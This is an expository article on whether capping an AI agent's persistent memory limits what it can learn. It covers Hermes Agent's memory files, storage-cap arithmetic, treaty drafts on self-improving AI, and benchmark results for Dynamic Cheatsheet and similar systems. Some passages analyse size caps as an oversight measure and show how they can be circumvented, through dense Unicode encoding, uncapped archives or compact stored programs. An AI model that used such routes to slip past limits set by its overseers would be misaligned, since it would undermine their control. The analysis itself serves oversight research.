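# Do limits on memory size bound what an AI agent can learn?

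## What an agent's persistent memory is and how its size can be limited

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands, reading files, searching the web or sending messages. It chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. The language model has usually finished training before anyone uses the agent, and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, no longer change. Many agents still improve at their work because they keep notes. An agent that loses an hour to a misconfigured server can write down the cause, and the next day the same model can read the note and fix the problem immediately.

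This way of learning matters to anyone who tests an AI system before releasing it, because the system can change after release without further training. One simple restraint would be to limit the size of the agent's notes, for example to a file of two thousand characters. Such a limit does not necessarily prevent the agent from learning much, because that depends on how the agent uses the file and on what counts as "much".

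### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a fixed model, a language model whose weights do not change. The model takes in text, outputs text and retains nothing between calls. In data compression terms, it is a decoder, because it turns a short stored text into behaviour. The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tools are programs that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a request for them. Persistent memory, or the store, is information outside the model's weights that the agent writes in one session and can read in a later one.

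A session runs as a loop. The software fills the context window with instructions, the user's request and some or all of the store. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and produces its next output. One of the tools it may request writes to the store. The next session starts with the same model and any changes to the store, but without the earlier context, so whatever the agent did not save has no influence on it.

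Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, is a convenient example because its developers publish exact figures. According to the feature's documentation page, *Persistent Memory*, the agent keeps two small text files, one for its own notes on projects, machines and lessons learned, and the other for a profile of the user. When a session starts, the software copies both files into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the head of the context. This copy doesn't change during the session, so a note the agent writes halfway through is saved to disk at once but enters the prompt only when the next session begins. To change either file, the agent must call a memory tool, which can add, edit or remove entries. Nous Research warns that small models, roughly those under 30 billion parameters, often reply that they will remember something without calling the tool, in which case nothing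 carries over to the next session.

Researchers often sort the contents of a memory store using three terms from the psychology of human memory. Episodic memory is a record of events, semantic memory consists of facts about the world, and procedural memory consists of instructions for how to do something, which can include programs that the agent wrote earlier and runs again. Nous Research's sample entries include all three kinds. A note that the agent moved a database from MySQL to PostgreSQL on 15 January 2026 is episodic, a note that a server runs Debian 12 is semantic, and a note not to use "sudo" (a command that grants administrator rights) for Docker commands is procedural. As originally worded, these entries are 56, 45 and 59 characters long, so they take up similar amounts of a limited memory, although they affect the agent's next session in quite different ways.

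### Characters, tokens, bytes and bits

A size cap is a fixed upper limit on the store, stated in characters, tokens, bytes or bits. Hermes Agent caps its notes file at 2,200 characters, which Nous Research equates to about 800 tokens, and its user profile at 1,375 characters, or about 500 tokens. Converting caps to bits makes it possible to compare those stated in different units. One bit can record a choice between two alternatives, so a symbol from an alphabet of *A* symbols can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, and a text of *N* such symbols at most *N* × log₂ *A* bits.

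If each character in the notes file takes one byte, or 8 bits, the limit of 2,200 characters comes to 17,600 bits. Counting tokens gives a lower figure. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size that some current models use, each token carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, so 800 tokens carry at most about 14,000 bits. The two results differ by about a fifth, which is unsurprising. Eight bits per character is a high estimate, because a byte has 256 possible values and plain English text uses fewer than a hundred of them. The token count is also only an estimate (both of Nous Research's conversions assume 2.75 characters per token), since the software enforces the limit in characters, not tokens.

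The gap is larger when the text is not plain English. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems, has room for 1,112,064 characters. If any of them may be used, each character can carry about 20 bits. A memory capped at 2,200 characters can then hold about 44,000 bits, two and a half times as many as with one-byte characters.

| How one counts the notes file | Bits per symbol, at most | Whole file, at most |
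|---|---|---|
| 2,200 characters from the 95 printable ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits, punctuation) | 6.6 | about 14,500 bits |
| 2,200 characters of one byte each | 8 | 17,600 bits |
| 800 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 | 17.6 | about 14,000 bits |
| 2,200 characters from the whole Unicode range | 20.1 | about 44,000 bits |

Under a character limit, a memory file can hold more than double the information that the usual conversion suggests, even if the agent uses only visible characters with assigned meanings. Unicode has more than 90,000 Chinese characters, and a free choice among them carries over 16 bits per character, or about 36,000 bits for the file. Nobody expects an agent to take its notes in a random mixture of a million symbols, many of which have no assigned meaning, and Nous Research blocks entries that contain invisible Unicode characters, as part of a scan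 for hidden instructions and attempts to leak credentials. These restrictions still allow the Chinese characters, so a cap meant to hold in the worst case has to be based on the most information the file could contain.

A cap in bytes avoids the problem, because a byte is always 8 bits. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, a character takes one to four bytes, so a file of 2,200 characters can take up as much as 8,800 bytes. A token cap is also fairly robust, since tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) generally use several tokens for a rare character. But each family of models has its own tokenizer, so if a developer replaces the model, the same cap of 800 tokens allows a different set of texts.

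All of these figures are upper limits on how much information a file could carry. Information theory addresses how much a given file actually carries for a reader that already knows a great deal.

### Why anyone sets a cap

The caps in products have little to do with safety. Nous Research says it limits memory to keep it focused and to keep the system prompt short. A shorter prompt saves money, because the two files together add about 1,300 tokens to every prompt and the operator pays for them whether or not the task needs them.

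When a new entry would push the notes file over its limit, the software returns an error rather than silently dropping old entries. In an example from Nous Research, the agent tries to add a 250-character entry to a file that already holds 2,100 characters. The error states how many characters the agent must free. The agent then has to shorten or remove existing entries and add the new one in a single batch, and the software checks the limit only against the final result. Nous Research recommends merging entries once the file is more than 80% full, for example by combining three separate remarks about a project into one description. The cap therefore shapes what the agent learns by forcing it to record its experience more concisely. But it is a weak barrier, because an operator can raise both limits in a configuration file, and Hermes Agent has other stores with no such cap, including a searchable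 archive of past conversations.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting storage as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with a human breadth of ability. They argued that designers should hold an AGI to roughly human limits in computing speed, working memory and long-term storage, and even give it some human biases. They estimated that a brain holds at most 10¹⁵ bits, at one bit for each connection between neurons, but recommended a much lower storage limit of about "10Mb" for an AGI. They took this figure from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and justified it by arguing that an AGI might organise its knowledge far more concisely than a brain does.

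They also wrote that more than "10 Gb" is unsafe. English Wikipedia was about 12 gigabytes of compressed text at the time, and a system with a permanent offline copy of something like it would have direct access to all human knowledge. In their view, that would make the system superintelligent in quality even if it thought no faster than a person.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy seem to confuse bits with bytes. Turing counted in binary digits, so his 10⁷ is ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. If their "10Mb" means ten megabytes, in keeping with the gigabytes of their Wikipedia comparison, their recommendation is eight times as large as the number it is based on. The same mistake seems to affect their estimate that disks with the capacity of a brain would cost at most about $50,000. At their price of five cents a gigabyte, $50,000 buys 10¹⁵ bytes, while 10¹⁵ bits cost only $6,250. In the passage they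 quote, moreover, Turing gives 10⁷ as a capacity that the machines of 1950 could practicably reach. He says he would be surprised if a satisfactory imitation of a person required more than 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. These problems leave the specific number without much support, but they don't undermine the general idea of a storage limit.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not claim that a storage limit would be enough. They conceded that a machine with limited hardware could still be superintelligent in quality, and that it could get around the limit by buying computing power online or altering its own structure. They therefore assumed that separate software restrictions would prevent these workarounds. They also acknowledged that a system under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent.

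Their proposed ten-megabyte cap covered the machine's entire long-term storage, including all its knowledge, while the cap in Hermes Agent covers only the notes that the agent adds to a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge. A model with 120 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes before the agent writes any notes, which is six times the amount that Trazzi and Yampolskiy called unsafe. The Wikipedia argument also fails, because language models have typically been trained on Wikipedia. Although 2,200 characters of notes take up less than a four-thousandth of ten megabytes, the system as a whole far exceeds the limits they had in mind.

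### What proposals to restrict self-improving AI cover

Several groups have drafted rules against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or one another. An agent that rewrites its own strategies seems to be doing this on a small scale, so one might expect the drafts to cover stored memory.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), published with the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists its four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below a superhuman level. The first condition, as starship006 quotes it, forbids an AI "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It exempts trivial functions and typo corrections, but covers a language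 model that trains itself by optimizing its parameters. In an online discussion, a co-author said the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimization rather than written as code by humans.

An agent's notes are hard to classify under this scheme. By one commenter's reading, the model that writes them is a found system, because the definition seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI. The notes are neither produced by an optimizer nor written by a human. One could argue that an agent that revises its own strategy file plays a major role in improving an AI, namely itself, but also that a two-line reminder is a trivial function. starship006 objects that the boundary between major and minor contributions is too fuzzy to enforce, and stored memory illustrates the difficulty. Neither ControlAI's summary of the plan nor the wording that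 starship006 quotes mentions stored notes or gives a size for them.

The later treaty drafts are more exact, and they leave note-taking outside the rules on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as a computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", such as its weights. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models explicitly excludes those that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Reading a notes file into the context is a form of prompting. The draft's definition of AI does include systems that learn from experience and improve their performance, so it covers an agent with a notes file, but the agent's use of the file does not count as training.

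The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a computation), prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³, and monitor training from 10²² upwards. It would also supervise any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or with more than those processors' combined 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. This is the only memory figure in the draft's definitions. It refers to the chips' working memory and is meant to prevent illicit training spread over many small clusters.

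*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines training in the same way, again excluding prompting. It adds a list of restricted research, which begins with improvements to the methods used to create frontier models. Because prompting is excluded, research into better note-taking by agents appears to fall outside that item. The inspection rules have a similar gap. They are meant to distinguish prohibited training from permitted inference, which is the ordinary running of a finished model, but an agent that learns by writing notes uses only inference. An international authority could close this gap later, since both drafts provide a procedure for changing technical definitions, and both forbid the development of superintelligence "by any means". But their current definitions and training thresholds set no limit,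 in characters, tokens or bytes, on what an agent may store.

Other plans also focus on computation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which compares several plans for a halt, describes a regime that relies mainly on strict limits on the computing used for training. The political statements of September 2026 are less specific. Twenty-two leaders signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, but according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text does not specify the technical thresholds for intervention. Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders' call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute with *We must pressure AI companies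 to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Of all these proposals, only Trazzi and Yampolskiy's gives an explicit figure for how much an AI system may store, which they took from Turing.

### What a cap might be meant to bound

A regulator or developer who wanted to write such a figure into a rule would have to decide what it was for. The most direct purpose is to limit how much information the agent stores. A bank might fear that an agent will carry customer data from one session into another. A cap in bytes limits how much the agent can carry, as long as it covers every place where the agent can write. For example, ten thousand random eight-digit account numbers cannot fit into 2,200 bytes under any encoding.

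A second purpose is to bound the ability gained, that is, how much better the agent performs with its store than with an empty one. Size is a much poorer guide to this. One of Nous Research's sample notes records that a certain server accepts remote logins on port 2222 instead of the standard port 22. There are 65,536 possible port numbers, so the useful part of the note holds at most 16 bits. Yet it lets an agent log in when it would otherwise try only the standard port and fail at every task on that server. A full file of stale diary entries, by contrast, might not improve the agent's performance at all.

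The third purpose is to keep the agent close to the system that was tested. Developers evaluate an agent in a particular state, perhaps with an empty store, and want the results to remain valid for the agent people are using six months later. A cap limits how much the stored text can differ between the two, but it is less clear that it limits how differently they behave. If the agent deletes the first word of its note "Don't use sudo for Docker commands", the file becomes only six characters shorter, counting the space, but the note is now an instruction to use sudo.

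## How an agent condenses experience into short notes and programs

How much an agent can learn under a size cap depends largely on how well it condenses what it has seen. This step is distillation, which here means turning a long record of experience into a short strategy, rule or program. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for training one model on another's outputs, which is a different thing.)

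*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes the step easy to follow, because its memory is plain text and the paper also tests it with an empty memory for comparison. The paper came out in April 2025 and mainly tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The conference version (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) followed in March 2026, but the experiments date from early 2025, and many newer models start from much higher scores.

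### The generator and the curator

Dynamic Cheatsheet works through a series of questions one at a time and normally calls the same model twice for each. On the first call the model is the generator. It receives the question and the current memory and produces an answer. On the second call, under different instructions, it is the curator. It receives the memory, the question and the answer, and writes a new memory to replace the old one. If *xᵢ* is the *i*-th question, *Mᵢ* the memory at that point and *ỹᵢ* the answer, the two steps are:

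*ỹᵢ* = Gen(*xᵢ*, *Mᵢ*)

*Mᵢ₊₁* = Cur(*Mᵢ*, *xᵢ*, *ỹᵢ*)

In this basic version, which the authors call cumulative, only the memory passes from one question to the next.

The curator has no access to the correct answers, so it has to judge whether a solution is right and whether any part of it would help with other questions. If so, it writes that part down in a reusable form. It also corrects or removes older entries and tries to keep the text compact. A wrong method that looks right can therefore get into the memory, and Suzgun and colleagues warn that it can cause errors across a group of similar questions.

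The generator's instructions tell the model to search the memory for strategies that apply and encourage it to write Python code, which the surrounding software runs. An agent with an empty memory gets the same instructions, so it can also solve problems by writing code.

A second version adds retrieval and changes the order. Before the model answers, the software looks up the three most similar earlier questions, together with the answers that the model gave to them. It measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. The curator updates the memory with these three cases in view, and only then does the generator answer:

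*Mᵢ* = Cur(*Mᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ*, *Rᵢ*)

*ỹᵢ* = Gen(*xᵢ*, *Mᵢ*)

Here *Rᵢ* stands for the retrieved cases. This version needs an archive of every past question and answer, and the archive grows even if the curator keeps the memory short.

Neither version has a fixed size cap. An unsigned note on the published code, also titled *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describes the memory as a single string of text that is replaced at each step, and says the code does not enforce the compression requested in the prompts. Suzgun and colleagues report token usage but not the length of the memory. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 370 tokens with a plain prompt, 494 with the fuller instructions and an empty memory, 1,035 with retrieval and 1,831 with the cumulative memory. Suzgun and colleagues argue that a good memory saves tokens in the long run because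 the model does not have to work out the same method again, but on this test the cumulative version used about five times as many tokens as the plain prompt.

### A program or a table of answers

The paper's largest gain is on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24, using each number once. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Language models of 2024 were bad at this when they did the arithmetic in words, because the puzzle requires trying many combinations without making a mistake.

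Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles. It solved 10% with a plain prompt, 19% with the fuller instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with memory and retrieval. Early on, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination. The curator saved it, and the generator reused roughly the same code from then on. The memory's text changed little after the first few puzzles.

A program for this job can be very short. The following one, an illustration and not GPT-4o's own code, takes up about 350 bytes:

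```python
from itertools import permutations
def solve(x):
    if len(x) == 1:
        try:
            return x[0] if abs(eval(x[0]) - 24) < 1e-6 else None
        except ZeroDivisionError:
            return None
    for a, b, *rest in permutations(x):
        for op in "+-*/":
            r = solve([f"({a}{op}{b})"] + rest)
            if r: return r
```

The program joins two of the numbers with one of the four arithmetic operations, which leaves a list one item shorter, and repeats this until one expression remains. If the expression doesn't equal 24, the program goes back and tries another order or operation. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, it returns `(((7+7)-11)*8)`.

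An agent could instead store the answers. If the numbers run from 1 to 13, as on playing cards, there are 1,820 different hands. A written solution takes about 11 bytes, counting the line break, so a table with one solution per hand would take about 20,000 bytes, nearly sixty times as much as the program. (Some hands have no solution, which would shorten the table a little.) The program is shorter than a table of 32 or more solutions, and GPT-4o saw 100 puzzles. Hermes Agent's notes file holds 2,200 characters. The program would fill about a sixth of that, while the full table would be about nine times the limit.

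A more compact encoding would make the table smaller. There are 24 ways to order four numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 combinations, so 13 bits are enough to identify one. At 13 bits per hand, the whole table would take about 3,000 bytes. That is still more than eight times the size of the program, and the agent would need another program to decode the table.

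A table of *n* answers at *b* bytes each takes up *n* × *b* bytes and grows with every case it covers, while a program has a fixed length *c* because it contains only what the cases have in common. The details of each case are supplied as input when the program runs, so they don't need to be stored. The code above also works unchanged for hands of five numbers, whereas a table would need a new entry for each of the 6,188 possible hands. In principle the same code covers hands of any length, and so an unlimited number of cases.

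The program takes less storage than a table but more computation. For a hand of four numbers that has no solution, it builds and checks 18,432 expressions, and for a hand of five about 8.8 million, whereas a table needs a single lookup. A size cap doesn't limit that computation. The program is also short partly because Python already includes the functions that list the possible orders and evaluate an expression, so they don't take up space in the store.

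Rules in ordinary language compress experience in the same way, but less exactly. A note to look for a repeating pattern in the remainders could help with thousands of problems in number theory, but the model must still recognise when the note applies and carry it out. In both cases, compression depends on the experiences having something in common. The account numbers in the earlier bank example share nothing that a rule could capture. The Game of 24 is close to the opposite extreme, since one procedure works for every hand.

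### Why a shorter memory can work better

An agent with no cap on memory size still has a reason to condense. Suzgun and colleagues tested a version that pasted the three most similar past questions and answers into the prompt word for word, with no curator. With this method, GPT-4o scored 6% on the Game of 24, compared with 19% with no memory. A solution for one set of numbers is usually useless for a similar set, and many of the retrieved solutions were presumably wrong. But raw cases sometimes work well. The same method took GPT-4o to 100% on a test that asked it to fill in the missing operators in equations such as "1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6", probably because the copied cases already contained code it could reuse.

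Keeping the entire history in the prompt worked poorly. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7% when the prompt held every earlier question and answer, and 50% with the cumulative memory. GPT-4o scored 20% with a plain prompt, 13.3% with the full history (according to the paper's table; the text gives 6.7%), and 40% with memory with retrieval.

*Dynamic Ledger*, a Stanford student project by Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko with Suzgun as mentor, tested the effect of clutter more directly. For each AIME problem, the students gave GPT-4o one correct strategy, derived from the published solution, and mixed in strategies for unrelated problems. GPT-4o answered 22.5% of the problems correctly with the right strategy alone, 19.2% with ten irrelevant ones added and 15.8% with fifty. The decline supports the case for a short memory, but 22.5% is surprisingly low, because the students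 report 24.1% for GPT-4o with an empty memory on a largely overlapping set of AIME problems. So either the correct strategies were of little help, or GPT-4o could not use them.

### What the memory added in early 2025

The table gives the results of Suzgun and colleagues in per cent. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro of professional-level multiple-choice questions. The headline figures compare the full system with a plain prompt. Part of that difference comes from better instructions, including the encouragement to write code, and would remain if the agent never saved anything. Memory contributes only the gain over the same agent with an empty store, which is the difference between the second column of numbers and either the third or the fourth.

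| Test (number of questions) | Model | Plain prompt | Full instructions, empty memory | Cumulative memory | Memory with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (100) | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation balancing (250) | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
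| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2020–2024 (133) | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering (250) | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.2 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

On equation balancing, GPT-4o and Claude both rose from 45–50% to 98–100%. The instructions alone raised GPT-4o's score to 88%, so the memory added at most 12 points. They raised Claude's score to only 56.4%, so most of its gain came from the memory.

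Claude's rise from 23% to 50% on AIME 2024 means 15 correct answers instead of 7. It got 11 right with an empty memory, so the memory's contents account for four, which are few to draw conclusions from. On the larger set of 133 questions, which gives clearer evidence, the best version of the memory added about 14 correct answers for Claude and one for GPT-4o.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether Claude could have gained as much from repeated attempts. They ran it three times on each AIME question and took the most common answer. This brought no improvement over a single attempt on either the 2024 or the 2025 exam.

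The replication by Gu and colleagues offers some support. On equation balancing, they measured 47.2% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt, 83.2% with an empty memory and about 94% with either version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. These scores are slightly below the original results, but the methods rank in the same order. Their AIME figures are less useful as a check because four of the five methods shared with the original paper have scores identical to the decimal, which suggests that they may have reused those numbers instead of measuring them again.

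### Where condensing failed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% on the Game of 24, while GPT-4o reached 99% by saving a program that solves the puzzles. Both had the same instructions and could write and save code, but Claude kept doing the arithmetic without code, so it never saved a general method to memory. A few hundred bytes were enough for the program, and both agents had room for it, so the difference in scores came from whether the model wrote it down.

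The memory could also lower scores. GPT-4o scored 51.6% on the engineering questions with an empty memory and 44% with the cumulative one. Such questions draw on many separate facts and formulas, so an entry from one question is less useful for the next, and a misleading entry can still distract the model. Suzgun and colleagues found that the method works best when the questions share a structure. They suggest putting simple, typical problems first, so that the agent has stored sound methods before it reaches the hard ones.

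Smaller models gained less. On AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 26.7% with an empty memory to 36.7% with stored notes, but on AIME 2025 it scored 13.3% both ways. GPT-4o-mini did worse on AIME 2024 with memory and retrieval (13.3%) than with a plain prompt (16.7%). The paper's explanation is that a weak model produces few correct solutions, so the curator has little worth saving, and that it is also worse at finding and applying the right entry. Giving smaller models the notes of larger ones had mixed results.

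The curator can also lose entries when it edits, because it has to rewrite the whole memory after each question, including the parts that should stay the same. Sometimes the models wrote a remark that the previous content was preserved instead of copying the content itself. The new text replaces the old, so only the remark is left. An agent can lose lessons this way even with unlimited storage.

### From one cheatsheet to libraries of skills

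Agents were saving programs before Dynamic Cheatsheet. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps a library of short programs for tasks such as crafting a tool. A new program can stay short by calling older ones by name instead of repeating their contents. Agent Workflow Memory, from 2024, applies distillation to web browsing. It looks for sequences of steps that recur across tasks and saves them as general procedures, with placeholders for details such as a product's name.

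ReasoningBank has a similar purpose for agents in general. Gu and colleagues describe it as distilling strategies from an agent's past runs into a structured bank. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) builds on Dynamic Cheatsheet by adding a separate reflection step, editing, and the removal of duplicates.

Gu and colleagues' own system, Dynamic Ledger, avoids rewriting everything at once by storing each strategy as a separate record, along with the problem that prompted it. The curator sees only the records that the software retrieved for the current question and can create, change or delete individual records, so it cannot accidentally damage the rest. GPT-4o scored 30.8% on AIME 2020–2024 with Dynamic Ledger and 24.8% with the better version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. With Dynamic Ledger, it also balanced every equation correctly.

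Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory*, took distillation much further, using two open models of roughly 30 billion parameters each, Qwen3-32B and Granite-4.2-30B. Each model solved 20,000 mathematics problems and 20,000 physics problems, then reviewed its own solutions and extracted short strategies from them. The researchers instructed it to replace specific numbers with symbols so that a strategy would apply beyond the problem it came from. Nobody checked whether the solutions were correct. After removing entries with the same name, the researchers had 133,279 strategies from Qwen and 42,144 from Granite.

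They then clustered the strategies with a statistical model that does not fix the number of clusters in advance. A strategy is more likely to join a cluster that is large and whose members resemble it, but it always has some chance of starting a new one. This produced 64 clusters for Qwen and 62 for Granite. For each new question, the software picks the five most relevant clusters and adds the most central strategy from each to the prompt.

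Before the system takes in any new experience, only 64 of Qwen's 133,279 strategies can reach the model. Qwen scored higher with these 64 than with an ordinary similarity search over the full library, when both methods supplied five strategies per question. It scored 77.8% against 75.6% on AIME 2025, 22.3% against 17.8% on 916 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and 27% against 21.7% on the physics test PhysReason. Supplying just one strategy per question raised its PhysReason score from 16.4% to 24.8%.

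Sixty-four short strategies might fit on a few pages. But to choose among them, the agent has to find the right cluster, and for that it stores the clusters' statistics and a small neural network with 560,000 parameters, which take up far more space than the strategies.

The number of clusters grew slowly as the system learned from new problems, from 64 to 85 while Qwen worked through the 916 problems of Omni-MATH. Accuracy reached 26.6%. When Ramji and colleagues made the system open new clusters much more readily, it ended with 206 and accuracy fell to 24.3%. They think the extra clusters added noise to the retrieval.

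### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Ramji and colleagues also ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on their two models, so their results can be roughly compared with those from 2025. The next table uses AIME 2025, a 30-question test included in both papers, and shows the better of the two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet for each model. For GPT-4o and Claude, "without memory" means the full instructions with an empty memory.

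| Model | Without memory | With Dynamic Cheatsheet | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10 | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 13 | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.1% | 78.9% | 8 | 27% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 73.3% | 81.1% | 8 | 29% |

The newer models gained fewer points, but they also had fewer errors left to correct, and their gain was larger as a share of those errors. The comparison has a serious weakness, because GPT-4o and Claude started with an empty memory, while Qwen and Granite started with the strategies from 40,000 practice problems. Ramji and colleagues' own clustered memory did better still, at 82.2% for Qwen and up to 85.6% for Granite.

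Without that head start, the gains were modest. Starting from an empty memory, the cumulative version of Dynamic Cheatsheet raised Qwen from 18.1% to 22.5% on Omni-MATH and Granite from 24.8% to 25.5%. On PhysReason, both models scored about a point lower with it than without it. The clustered memory did better on all of these tests, gaining about 2 to 7 points. The tests left plenty of room for improvement, so a more likely reason for the small gains is that no single short method solves most olympiad or physics problems, whereas one does for the Game of 24.

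Early results from reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, suggested the same thing. Suzgun and colleagues found only minimal or inconsistent gains for DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to produce reliable strategies and to solutions that were far too long. That explanation is strange, because both models were stronger at mathematics than GPT-4o. Such models may already work out much of what a short note would contain.

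The results for GPT-5 are also mixed. Gu and colleagues tested it on 100 questions about recognising sensitive information. It scored 87% without memory and 84% or 87% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, depending on the version. With their Dynamic Ledger it scored 91%, but with another of their designs, which retrieved strategies by text alone, it fell to 75%. With 100 questions, a difference of three or four points could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for a drop of twelve.

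None of these experiments used one of the strongest models of 2026, and none repeated the Game of 24 on a newer model. The evidence suggests that memory adds fewer points on tests where models already do well, but it does not show a general decline. Whether memory still helps a stronger model probably depends on what the memory holds. A model no longer needs a stored strategy such as "write a brute-force program" once it thinks of that strategy unprompted, but even a better model needs a note of a server's unusual port number, because it could not know the number in advance. Mathematics exams don't require facts of this kind.

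## How to measure what the store adds to an agent's ability

An agent may do better after a month of note-taking because of its notes, or because of better instructions, extra attempts or easier tasks. To find out what the notes add, an experimenter has to change the store and keep everything else the same.

### The memory contribution

Let *S*(*M*) be an agent's average score on a fixed set of tasks when its store contains *M*, and let ∅ stand for an empty store. The memory contribution is then:

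*C*(*M*) = *S*(*M*) − *S*(∅)

The scores with and without the stored notes have to come from the same fixed model, with the same tools, instructions and limits on tokens, time and attempts. Even the instructions on how to use the notes should stay in place when there are no notes.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) applies this formula to coding agents. Its 111 tasks come from real software projects, and an agent solves a task if its changes pass the automated tests. Each model attempts every task four times with notes and four times without. Because both conditions use the same tasks, an unusually hard task affects both scores equally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends such item-by-item comparisons because they leave less uncertainty than comparing two overall scores.

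A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content, so a good experiment also includes a test with the store full of irrelevant text, as long as the real notes. The difference in performance between irrelevant text and an empty store is the effect of length alone, and the difference between the real notes and irrelevant text is the effect of the notes' content.

Irrelevant text often makes little difference. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of which news outlets six models cite, used a memory about houseplants as a placebo and found no detectable average change in any of five measures. Two of the models shifted on one measure each, but one or two such results are likely by chance in 30 comparisons. Filler that looks like genuine notes is a riskier placebo. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), researchers replaced the facts in an agent's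 summary of its situation with invented ones in the same format, and the agent looked up more information than before in all 20 runs.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a particularly clean version of the experiment, which copied agents partway through long tasks, just after the software had cleared their context. One copy kept its memory files, another got blank files, and a third got files of the same length from another task. Compared with keeping the original files, blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and files from another task lowered it by 11.5. These agents had extra training in using memory files, so other agents might lose less.

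Moving the store tests where the gain comes from. If the same model on a clean machine, with nothing but the store, no longer benefits, then something outside the store was responsible, such as a program left on the old machine's disk. Moving the store to a different model shows whether the notes help only the model they came from. For *VibeMemBench*, the researchers prepared short notes on earlier repairs in the same software projects. They kept only tasks on which a note had helped one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then gave the notes to five others:

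| Model | Empty store | Irrelevant text | Notes | Gain from notes (95% interval, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 54.3% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | not tested | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 69.1% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | not tested | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) |

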